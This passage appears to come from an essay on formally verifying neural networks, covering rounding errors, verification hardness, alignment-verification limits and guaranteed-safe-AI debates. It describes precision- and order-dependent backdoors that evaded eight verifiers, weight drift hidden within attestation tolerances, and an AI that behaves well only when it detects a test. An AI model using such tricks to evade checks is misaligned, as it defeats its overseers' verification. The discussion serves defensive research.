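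Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now aims to explain everything that is purely a matter of computation, and to learn only facts about the inputs from data. ARC would prefer the simplest facts about the inputs that imply the network's performance. The claim that a model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so this preference should exclude it. Christiano acknowledges that separating facts about computation from facts about inputs will take real work, and he wants to explain networks in fully specified environments first.

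## Whether the theorem describes the network that runs

Most of the theorems so far assume exact real numbers, and several assume infinitely small training steps. Real networks use rounded numbers and run on chips that add thousands of terms in parallel, so a statement that is true of the idealized network can be false of the one that runs.

### Sums that depend on their order

A 32-bit floating-point number stores 24 significant binary digits. From 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 up to twice that, it can represent only even whole numbers. The exact sum 16,777,216 + 1 lies halfway between two of them, and the standard rule rounds it back to 16,777,216. So the order of a sum matters:

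(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In 64-bit arithmetic both sums are 1, but the same thing happens there at 2⁵³.

Almost every neuron computes a long sum, and GPUs often add the terms in an order that depends on the hardware (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026, *Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders*). Because of rounding, the order can change the result, so the same weights can give different outputs on different machines.

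Rounding can also break a property that holds for every real input. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|), which never decreases over the reals but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. Its computed value is 1 at 16,777,216 and about 0.9999999 at 16,777,218, the next 32-bit number.

Rounding affects training too. The 16-bit format bfloat16 stores only 8 significant binary digits. Suppose the two-weight model starts at (3, 0) with a step size of 1/256 and does all its arithmetic in bfloat16. The first update should lower both weights by 1/256. But numbers near 3 are 1/64 apart in this format, so the first weight rounds back to 3, and since later updates are no larger, it never moves. The second weight falls to −0.5 and stops there, because the update has shrunk to 1/512 and is also lost to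 rounding.

| Arithmetic | Final weights | Prediction on (1, 1), where the label is 2 | Prediction on (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | (2.5, −0.5) | 2 | 2.5 |
| bfloat16 | (3, −0.5) | 2.5 | 3 |

In exact arithmetic the loss tends to zero and w₁ − w₂ never changes, but neither is true in bfloat16. Engineers usually keep a more precise copy of the weights to keep the loss from stalling, which reduces the problem but does not guarantee that it is gone.

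### Gradients at the weights a computer can store

Automatic differentiation (AD) is correct at almost every real input, but it could still be wrong at every number a computer can store, because there are only finitely many of them.

Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, give a program for which it is. A simpler version of their example starts with x and, for every number c that the computer can store, adds

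ReLU(x − c) − ReLU(c − x) − (x − c).

Each of these expressions is always zero, so the program denotes x, whose derivative is 1. But with the usual convention that ReLU has slope 0 at 0, AD gives the expression for c a derivative of −1 at x = c. AD therefore computes the program's derivative as 0 at every number the computer can store.

Nobody trains a network like that, and Lee and colleagues prove that many ordinary networks don't have the problem. Their main theorem is that if every neuron has its own bias, a weight added just before the activation function, AD returns the true derivative with respect to the weights wherever that derivative exists.

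The proof depends on the bias. Suppose a neuron's input is exactly at the kink of its ReLU. Changing only the bias moves the input across the kink, so the neuron's output has a different slope on each side. If the whole network is nevertheless differentiable there, its output can't be sensitive to this neuron, so AD multiplies whatever slope it uses at the kink by zero.

The network has no derivative at some settings of its weights. These make up at most n/|M| of all storable settings, where n is the total number of kinks in the activation functions and |M| is the number of values each weight can take. For a million ReLUs, the bound is about 0.02% with 32-bit weights, but with 16-bit weights it is above 100% and so useless. Even where the derivative doesn't exist, AD with the usual conventions returns a limit of true derivatives at nearby weights.

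The theorem about true derivatives applies to a network's output for a single input, and Lee and colleagues say it doesn't extend easily to a loss over several examples. Convolutional layers usually share biases between neurons, so they need a weaker theorem. Networks with max pooling, or with connections that skip around a ReLU, may not be covered.

The theorems restrict the weights to storable numbers but assume that automatic differentiation makes no rounding errors. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment that suggests how much this matters. In it, Bertoin and colleagues computed gradients with the slope of ReLU at 0 set first to 0 and then to 1, and estimated the share of weight settings for which the choice changed the gradient. With 64-bit arithmetic, the estimate was zero in every case. With 32-bit or 16-bit arithmetic, it was often large, and sometimes 100%.

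*Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) includes rounding. It proves that a seven-layer network can have almost any chosen outputs together with almost any chosen computed gradients, even if the two are unrelated. The construction adds two networks. One produces the chosen outputs, but small weights shrink its gradient until it rounds to zero, just as multiplying 1 by 2⁻¹⁰⁰ twice gives exactly zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The other always outputs zero but has the chosen gradient.

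Attackers use these gradients, which are taken with respect to the inputs, to find harmful changes to an image, whereas training uses gradients with respect to the weights. The construction also treats every possible input separately, so it isn't evidence that trained networks behave this way. But it does show that any theorem guaranteeing that computed gradients are close to true ones must restrict the weights or the program.

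### Certified networks that give the wrong answer

Rounding can also defeat proofs about finished weights. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested image classifiers with the verifier MIPVerify. They darkened each image until the verifier only just certified it, then used the verifier to find the allowed change that came closest to altering the classifier's answer. They applied that change and then randomly adjusted the resulting image's pixels by up to 0.0000002.

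The test used 64 images and five standard ways of computing the same convolutional layers, which made 320 cases. In 82 of them, the running network changed its answer inside the region the verifier had certified. One fast GPU method accounted for 32 of the 82.

Certifying a slightly larger region than necessary is a sensible remedy when no attacker has chosen the network's weights, since the failures occurred on images that Jia and Rinard had deliberately moved to the edge of what the verifier would certify. But the extra margin guarantees nothing unless someone also bounds the rounding error, and an attacker who chooses the weights can magnify that error.

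Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, hid a neuron in a digit classifier. The neuron computes a sum like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit and 1 in 64-bit arithmetic, and it controls a backdoor that changes the classifier's answers. Accuracy was 98.11% at one precision and 0.11% at the other. In another version, the backdoor depended on the order of addition. In PyTorch on a GPU, that version scored 0.11% on images processed one at a time and 98.11% on images processed in batches of ten.

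Their hardest test for verifiers uses a neuron that adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³. Adding from left to right in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic gives 512. If 2⁵³ comes first, each 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0. Interval arithmetic in the left-to-right order gives exactly 512, which is correct for real numbers but excludes the 0 that a machine adding in a different order might return. All eight verifiers they tested missed the backdoor that uses this neuron, as well as the one that depends on precision. One was β-CROWN, part of the α,β-CROWN system that won the 2026 verification competition.

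Szász and colleagues conclude that a verifier should follow the order of additions, precision and rounding rules of the machine that will run the network. This is feasible if the machine always adds in the same order, but if the order can vary, covering every possible order may take a great deal of computation.

Another option is to make the order of addition irrelevant. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed numbers, so that every exact sum lies on a grid. If the grid spacing is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding each computed sum to the nearest grid point gives the exact sum.

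Rounding does not limit what a network can represent, however. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for any function of inputs between −1 and 1, some floating-point network returns the correctly rounded value at every storable input. Interval analysis of that network also gives the exact smallest and largest outputs on any box of inputs. This holds even if the activation function returns its input unchanged, because rounding is itself nonlinear. In exact real arithmetic, such a network could compute only a linear function plus a constant.

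If a robust floating-point classifier exists, there is also a network that gives the same answers and whose robustness is easy to prove. Park and colleagues extend exact representation to any fixed summation order and to activation functions with small errors in their last digits. Both papers construct the weights directly, and neither proves that training would find them.

### TorchLean's readings of one graph

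George and colleagues designed TorchLean so that a theorem has to specify which arithmetic it is about. Take the graph of operations for (x + 1) − x, whose meaning depends on the number system:

| Number system | Input x | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Real numbers | 16,777,216 | 1 |
| 32-bit floating point | 16,777,216 | 0 |
| Intervals | 16,777,216 to 16,777,218 | −1 to 3 |
| Affine bounds | 16,777,216 to 16,777,218 | 1 |

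Affine bounds are linear formulas in the input, so the two x's cancel here. Computed with exact arithmetic, they give the tightest range. That range is correct for the real numbers but excludes the 0 that a 32-bit machine returns. The interval includes 0 only because it is loose.

The theorem that backpropagation returns the true derivative uses the real-number reading. For a supported graph G, it states that

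backprop(G, x, u) = J(x)ᵀ·u,

where J(x) is the Jacobian of the function that G denotes and u has one entry per output. Multiplication by J(x)ᵀ is called the adjoint of the derivative. The proof combines the rules for single operations by induction. If a value has several uses, their contributions to the gradient add up. For x·x at x = 3, each use of x contributes 3, and the total is 6, as it should be. Operations with kinks, such as ReLU, need extra conditions at the point in question.

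A graph counts as supported if someone has proved the rule for each of its operations. George and colleagues also prove that translating a model into a graph preserves its meaning, but only for a restricted class of programs.

TorchLean has two models of rounded arithmetic. One computes each operation exactly and then rounds, which makes it easier to prove how errors build up. The other, IEEE32Exec, reproduces 32-bit arithmetic bit by bit. George and colleagues prove that the two agree on basic arithmetic as long as no result is infinite or undefined. But IEEE32Exec is slow. One stage of designing a controller took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in IEEE32Exec, roughly 80,000 times as long.

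Larger models therefore need GPU kernels, the low-level programs that carry out operations such as matrix multiplication and attention. The proof does not cover these kernels. For each one, TorchLean states the condition that its output should match the operation's 32-bit meaning, either exactly or within a tolerance. George and colleagues treat these conditions as testable assumptions and warn that some kernels may add terms in an order that varies between runs.

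The proof doesn't cover ordinary processors either. When George and colleagues checked bounds for 30 digit-classification problems, they used Lean's fast built-in floating-point numbers, whose behavior Lean's proof checker can't verify. They list all these assumptions explicitly.

### Replaying and attesting a training run

If a training run is bit-exact, anyone with the same code, data and seed can repeat it and get identical weights. *TAO* (2025) describes systems that achieve this across different GPUs by training at higher precision and logging rounding decisions. This slows training considerably and takes considerable engineering work.

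TAO's method accepts small differences by setting a tolerance for each operation. If two parties disagree about a result, they narrow the dispute to a single operation that takes little compute to check. Attestation goes further than replay by producing a record that a stated program ran on stated data. Either secure hardware signs the record or a cryptographic proof backs it.

Both methods help establish that the stated procedure produced these weights. This would expose a developer who secretly changed the data, and it identifies a specific run to which a theorem about the program can apply. But a faithful run can still produce a bad result. Accurate records of the two-weight model's runs to (1, 1) and (2.5, −0.5) would both pass every check. The bfloat16 run that stalled at (3, −0.5) is also repeatable, but a bit-exact record of it doesn't turn a theorem about real numbers into one about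 rounded numbers.

Tolerances can also let someone alter the trained network without failing a check. Suppose a checker accepts an error of up to 0.000001 in each weight at every step. Someone could raise w₁ and lower w₂ by that amount each time. The sum wouldn't change, so the gradient would never correct the drift. After 100,000 steps, the prediction on (1, 0) would have moved by 0.1, although every step had passed.

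### Evidence that would settle the question

Rounding matters most for worst-case proofs, because an attacker can search for the rare input or arrangement of weights where rounding changes the answer. It hardly matters for a bound from fresh test examples, which holds at any precision as long as the machine and its settings stay the same.

For a trained network, the decisive test would be to build a verifier that rounds its bounds outward and covers every order of addition the deployed machine might use. If it still certified nearly all the inputs that current verifiers do, rounding would be an engineering problem. The guarantee would also require a proof, or at least an explicit assumption, that the GPU kernels follow the modeled arithmetic.

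For training, researchers could repeat a run with the same seed and data order while varying the numerical precision and the order of addition, then compare the learned functions on familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If these functions differed much less than functions learned from different seeds, a theorem about training in exact arithmetic might describe individual runs well. If they differed as much, the theorem could at best describe the distribution of outcomes. Proving that the theorem describes individual runs would require a bound on how far rounding can change the learned function over a whole run, and nobody has one for a realistic network.

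## Whether size or specification is the real obstacle

A verifier needs an exact statement of the property and enough time to check it. Either can be missing without the other. If a chatbot were only a table of 1,000 canned answers, anyone could read the whole program in a day, but nobody could prove that its answers will never harm a reader, because harm has no exact definition. For the small transformers that find the largest of four numbers, the property fits on one line, and the difficulty is the length of the proof.

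If the main problem with large networks is size, faster verifiers and cheaper proofs will help. If it is specification, they won't help much.

### Why verification is NP-hard

Satisfiability is the problem of setting each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula is true. It is NP-complete, so a method that solved every formula quickly could also be used to quickly solve every other problem whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

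We can turn any formula of the usual kind into a small ReLU network. Each variable becomes an input between 0 (false) and 1 (true). Each clause, such as "a or b or not c", becomes a neuron:

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

When the inputs are exactly 0 or 1, this neuron returns 0 if the clause is true and 1 if it is false. For each variable we also add the term a − ReLU(2a − 1), which is the distance from a to the nearer of 0 and 1. The output f is the sum of all these terms.

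If some assignment makes the formula true, f is 0 there. If none does, f is at least 1 everywhere, because rounding any input to the nearest assignment leaves some clause false. Suppose that clause's three variables lie at distances d₁, d₂ and d₃ from their rounded values. The clause's neuron then returns at least 1 − d₁ − d₂ − d₃, and the distance terms add back d₁ + d₂ + d₃.

The property "f is above ½ for every input" holds exactly when the formula has no solution, so a verifier that was fast on every network would also solve satisfiability quickly. A formula with 100 variables and 430 clauses needs only 630 neurons, in a network with one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that verifying such shallow networks is hard on any set of inputs that contains a small ball, and credits Katz and colleagues with the earlier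 result for deep networks.

The number of inputs matters more than the number of neurons. Each neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a flat boundary. With d inputs, n such boundaries divide the input space into at most about nᵈ pieces. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives algorithms whose running time grows roughly like N^((ℓ−1)d), where ℓ is the number of layers and N is the length of the network's description in bits. For a three-layer network, the exponent is 4 if the network takes two inputs and 6,144 if it takes the 3,072 numbers in a small color photograph.

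The same paper proves that no algorithm can do much better in general if satisfiability takes time exponential in the number of variables, an assumption known as the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). In October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted the ETH. If the refutation is correct, the proof no longer establishes this lower bound, but NP-hardness doesn't depend on the ETH. Nothing changes in practice yet. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that even the better version of the new algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, and no computer could store a larger one.

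### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-hardness rules out a method that is fast on every network, but it doesn't show that any particular network is hard. α,β-CROWN settled most of the problems in the 2026 competition even though its worst-case running time is exponential.

Trained weights contain plenty of randomness, but random noise in the weights doesn't make exact verification easy (*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, 2026). In linear programming, by contrast, the simplex algorithm takes exponential time on some contrived problems, but adding a little random noise to the numbers in any problem makes its expected running time polynomial. Noise probably doesn't help verification because the network built from a formula still works after small changes to its weights. With 630 neurons, changing every weight by up to a millionth moves f by less than 0.1,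 so a threshold of ½ still separates formulas with a solution from those without one.

That result still starts from a contrived network. Nobody has proved that gradient descent on ordinary data tends to produce networks that are hard to verify, or that it avoids them. Developers also only need a verifier that works on the network they deploy, and they can discard a network that is too hard to verify and train another. That option is limited, though, because α,β-CROWN often failed to verify even small trained transformers.

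A theorem could remove the objection by showing that some realistic kind of training yields, with high probability, networks that a verifier can handle in polynomial time. A proof that training on natural data builds puzzles like the one above into networks would confirm it. Until someone proves either, researchers could train networks of increasing size on the same data and count how many cases a verifier must split to prove the same property. Steady exponential growth in that count would suggest that the worst case is typical.

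### Rice's theorem

Some skeptics go further and argue that nobody can prove a trained network is safe. They regard the network as an arbitrary program, and they take Rice's theorem to mean that nobody can prove anything interesting about arbitrary programs.

By Rice's theorem, if some programs compute functions with a given property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its function has the property. For example, a checker that could always determine whether a program ever gives harmful advice could also be used to decide whether any program Q halts. We would write a new program that runs Q silently and then gives harmful advice, and run the checker on it. The new program gives the advice exactly when Q halts, and Turing proved that no algorithm can decide whether Q halts for every Q.

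The proof depends on programs that may run forever, but a feedforward network performs a fixed number of operations on each input. In finite-precision arithmetic it also has only finitely many possible inputs, so the question is decidable by trying them all. This is impossible in practice, because a digit classifier that reads 784 pixels with 256 shades each has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible inputs.

The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from proving facts about one particular program, as Xavier Leroy and his colleagues did for the CompCert compiler. Defenders of the argument reply that a laboratory must be able to check whatever its training produces, which is nearly as hard as checking arbitrary programs. But the laboratory can use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know" and reject every network that the checker can't verify. Rice's theorem allows such a checker, but it doesn't determine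 how many good networks would be rejected, which is a practical question.

A language model that runs in a loop and can store unlimited notes comes closer to meeting the theorem's assumptions. But if its memory and running time have a fixed limit, every such question is decidable again.

### A trilemma for alignment verification

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verifier can have all three of these properties:

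- Soundness: it never certifies a misaligned system.
- Completeness: it never rejects an aligned system.
- Tractability: its running time grows at most polynomially with the number of weights.

Agarwal first argues that a sound and complete verifier can't be tractable. For systems that can carry out any computation, this follows from Rice's theorem, but Agarwal acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover deployed language models, which have fixed context windows and finite precision. For those models, the argument relies on NP-hardness and assumes that P ≠ NP. This second argument doesn't apply to every nontrivial property, though Agarwal claims it does. For example, some networks give a positive output when every input is zero and others don't, but running a network once on that input shows whether it has the property.

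Agarwal then argues that a sound and tractable verifier can't be complete. The example is a classifier with one parameter θ that takes an input x between 0 and 1 and returns 1 if x is above θ and 0 otherwise. It counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so a verifier that tests only other inputs can't tell them apart. Agarwal shows that, for any n test inputs, the limit on θ can be set so that a sound verifier must reject every aligned classifier in an interval of θ values with length at least 1/(2(n + 1)).

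But a verifier with access to the weights can read θ and compare it with 0.05. That verifier is sound, complete and fast. Agarwal's proof works only if the verifier can do nothing with a network except run it, and the paper's definition of a verifier does not include that restriction.

Agarwal's experiment uses a method that doesn't have this limitation. It trains a network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons to return at least 0.5 on the square where both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. Interval bounds, which cover infinitely many inputs in one pass, certified this property on up to 49% of the square and were inconclusive from 64% upward. An exact verifier could check the whole square almost immediately, because the 32 neurons divide it along straight lines into at most 529 pieces, and the network is linear on each piece. Agarwal nevertheless presents the result as confirmation of the trilemma.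 The property may also be false on part of the square, since the network's accuracy on a test grid was only 95%.

The trilemma still holds for ReLU networks if P ≠ NP, because it then follows from NP-hardness alone. Agarwal expects the limit on testing to remain even if P = NP. But for a verifier that can read the weights, a proof that P = NP would remove the whole trilemma for feedforward networks and linear properties, at least in theory. Agarwal also assumes that a mathematical function scores how aligned each system is. The trilemma is therefore about how hard it is to check a specification, and would hold even if writing one were easy.

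### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Many judgments about which programs are too large to verify date from when people wrote the proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the formal-methods company Theorem in which the language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

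The specifications came from fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs and check for failures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that at each of the 239 entry points, the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The work took a few weeks, and the core of the proof assistant Rocq checked the results. The proofs assume a model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, a single thread and a fixed amount of memory, and they don't rule out other kinds of bugs.

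A program that accepts up to 64 megabytes has more than 10 to the power of 150 million possible inputs, far more than the digit classifier has. A huge number of inputs is therefore no obstacle in itself if there is a good reason why they all behave alike. However, the proofs total about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

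Written code has two advantages over a network's weights for anyone trying to prove how it behaves. A programmer usually has an argument in mind for why the code works, such as that a loop never reads past the end of a list because it stops at the list's length. An AI system can find that argument and turn it into a proof. The programmer has also divided the code into functions with separate purposes, so the proof can deal with them one at a time. Nobody had such an argument in mind for a network's weights or assigned purposes to its neurons. Gross and colleagues had to work out for themselves why their tiny transformers worked and what the parts did before they could shorten their proofs.

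Failures are also easier to repair in code than in a network. When a proof failed because of a bug, Claude could patch the program, but changing a few weights to fix one answer may change many others. Proving the absence of crashes is also less useful for a network, since a forward pass that never crashes can still return a wrong answer.

Making proofs easier to produce should help most with the code around the network. George and colleagues had to assume that GPU kernels match 32-bit arithmetic, and AI systems may be able to prove this for some kernels. Researchers could test whether weights are different from code by giving an AI prover the 77 transformer problems that α,β-CROWN left unsolved. The properties are already formal, so specification couldn't explain a failure. If the prover found short proofs and their length grew slowly in larger networks, network size would matter much less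 than most people think.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications, models and assumptions become the bottleneck. They work for a verification company, which has an interest in this conclusion, but the library project supports it. Claude's specifications came from tests programmers had already written. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows RFC 1950, a published standard. No such standard exists for most of what people want from a language model.

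### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

Some researchers expect formal guarantees to cover AI systems acting in the world. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple and colleagues propose three components: a world model that describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue for a similar approach in *Provably Safe Systems*.

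The best argument for this approach is that people can check a proof without trusting whoever wrote it. A capable AI system might behave well only when it detects a test, but a correct checker will reject any invalid proof it writes. People also need to find a proof only once, and they can use a guarantee about one component as an assumption in a proof about a larger system.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that size and specification are both obstacles. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used Python testing library Hypothesis, supports formal verification as one method among several. Even a small language model, however, has a few billion weights, far more than current tools can usefully handle. Using a world model, in this view, only moves the specification problem, because someone must then show that the model matches the real world. Hatfield-Dodds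 would rather list specific threats and examine each one directly.

The disagreement is clearest over machines that synthesize DNA. Tegmark and Omohundro want such machines to carry proofs that they are safe. Hatfield-Dodds replies that proving a sequence harmless to humans would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody knows what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Defenders answer that the proposal includes narrower guarantees, such as proof that a machine can't make certain pathogens or run without the right credentials.

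The defenders are right that this is feasible, because checking whether a sequence matches a list only requires comparing strings of letters. But the proof wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence that nobody had listed. It would show that the machine can't make anything on the list, while the skeptics object to the broader claim that it can't make anything harmful.

Dalrymple and colleagues want a proof that the risk stays below a conservative bound, which they don't think requires a perfect world model. This approach helps where engineers understand the main sources of error, as they often do for bridges. But for a new virus, nobody knows how much a model leaves out, so nobody can tell whether the bound is conservative.

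Physical machines raise another difficulty, because a proof about a Mars lander's software doesn't rule out a broken transistor. Similarly, the buyer of a DNA synthesizer needs evidence that the machine on the bench matches the one in the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that detects tampering and erases its secret keys. That would make cheating harder, but showing that the sensors detect every kind of tampering would take physics and inspection as well as proof.

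Another proposal is to have AI systems write verified software to replace opaque networks. Hatfield-Dodds likes this idea but doubts that explicit software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Restricting AI systems to being tools doesn't solve the problem either, because a user can run a tool in a loop that repeatedly asks it for the best next action and automatically carries it out. Proofs are becoming easier to produce, which strengthens the case for verified software but doesn't resolve either objection.

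### "The model never gives harmful advice"

When we try to formalize a desirable property of a model, the difficulty begins with specifying the property. The model is already an exact mathematical object, defined by its weights, arithmetic and sampling procedure, and a fixed context window allows only finitely many prompts.

Language models usually choose each token at random, and in exact arithmetic the standard formula gives every token a positive probability. A model that samples from all of them can therefore produce any text, including harmful advice, so it is false that the model "never" gives such advice. We could instead require the probability of harmful advice to be below one in a billion for every prompt, which is a precise requirement if "harmful" is precisely defined.

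These are some ways to define it:

| Formal version | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| No answer contains a phrase from a fixed list | The model can paraphrase, and the list may block "never mix bleach with ammonia" |
| A fixed classifier never rates an answer as harmful | The classifier makes mistakes, and training a model to satisfy it rewards answers that exploit them |
| Every answer that recommends a listed drug includes the warnings in a fixed database | The database may be incomplete, and most advice isn't about drugs |
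| In a stated model of users, the probability of harm is below a set limit | Real users may differ from the model |

The phrase list is the crudest version and the easiest to prove, because a filter on the output can enforce it whatever the network's weights are. The classifier makes size a problem again, because the verifier has to reason about two networks at once.

Even a better classifier couldn't detect some harms from the text alone. Suppose two people type the same question about a headache, and the model gives both the same answer, recommending ibuprofen. One of them has a stomach ulcer, which ibuprofen can cause to bleed, but doesn't mention it. Because the text is identical in both cases, no function of it can label one answer harmful and the other harmless. Formalizing the program alone can't capture this difference, because it depends on a fact about the user that the program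 never receives.

A designer can respond by requiring a warning about ulcers, which leads back to the database, or by modeling the users, as Dalrymple and colleagues would. The designer could then prove that the probability of harm is below the limit if 2% of users have an ulcer and half of them ignore warnings, but would need data to support those two percentages. Someone must also define harm formally, which means taking a side on disputed questions such as whether advice to leave a secure job is harmful.

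Defenders can reasonably answer that partial specifications are still valuable, just as it is useful to prove that a software library never crashes without proving that it does everything its users want. People can test whether a partial specification is good enough for a given purpose. Developers could choose a narrow task, such as advice on drug doses, publish a formal specification and prove that their system meets it. They could then pay outsiders for each answer they find that satisfies the specification but that a panel of doctors judges harmful. The skeptics would be wrong about that task if a long and well-funded search found almost none. If every correction to the specification were followed by a new batch of harmful answers, specification would be the real obstacle there, even if proofs became easy to produce.
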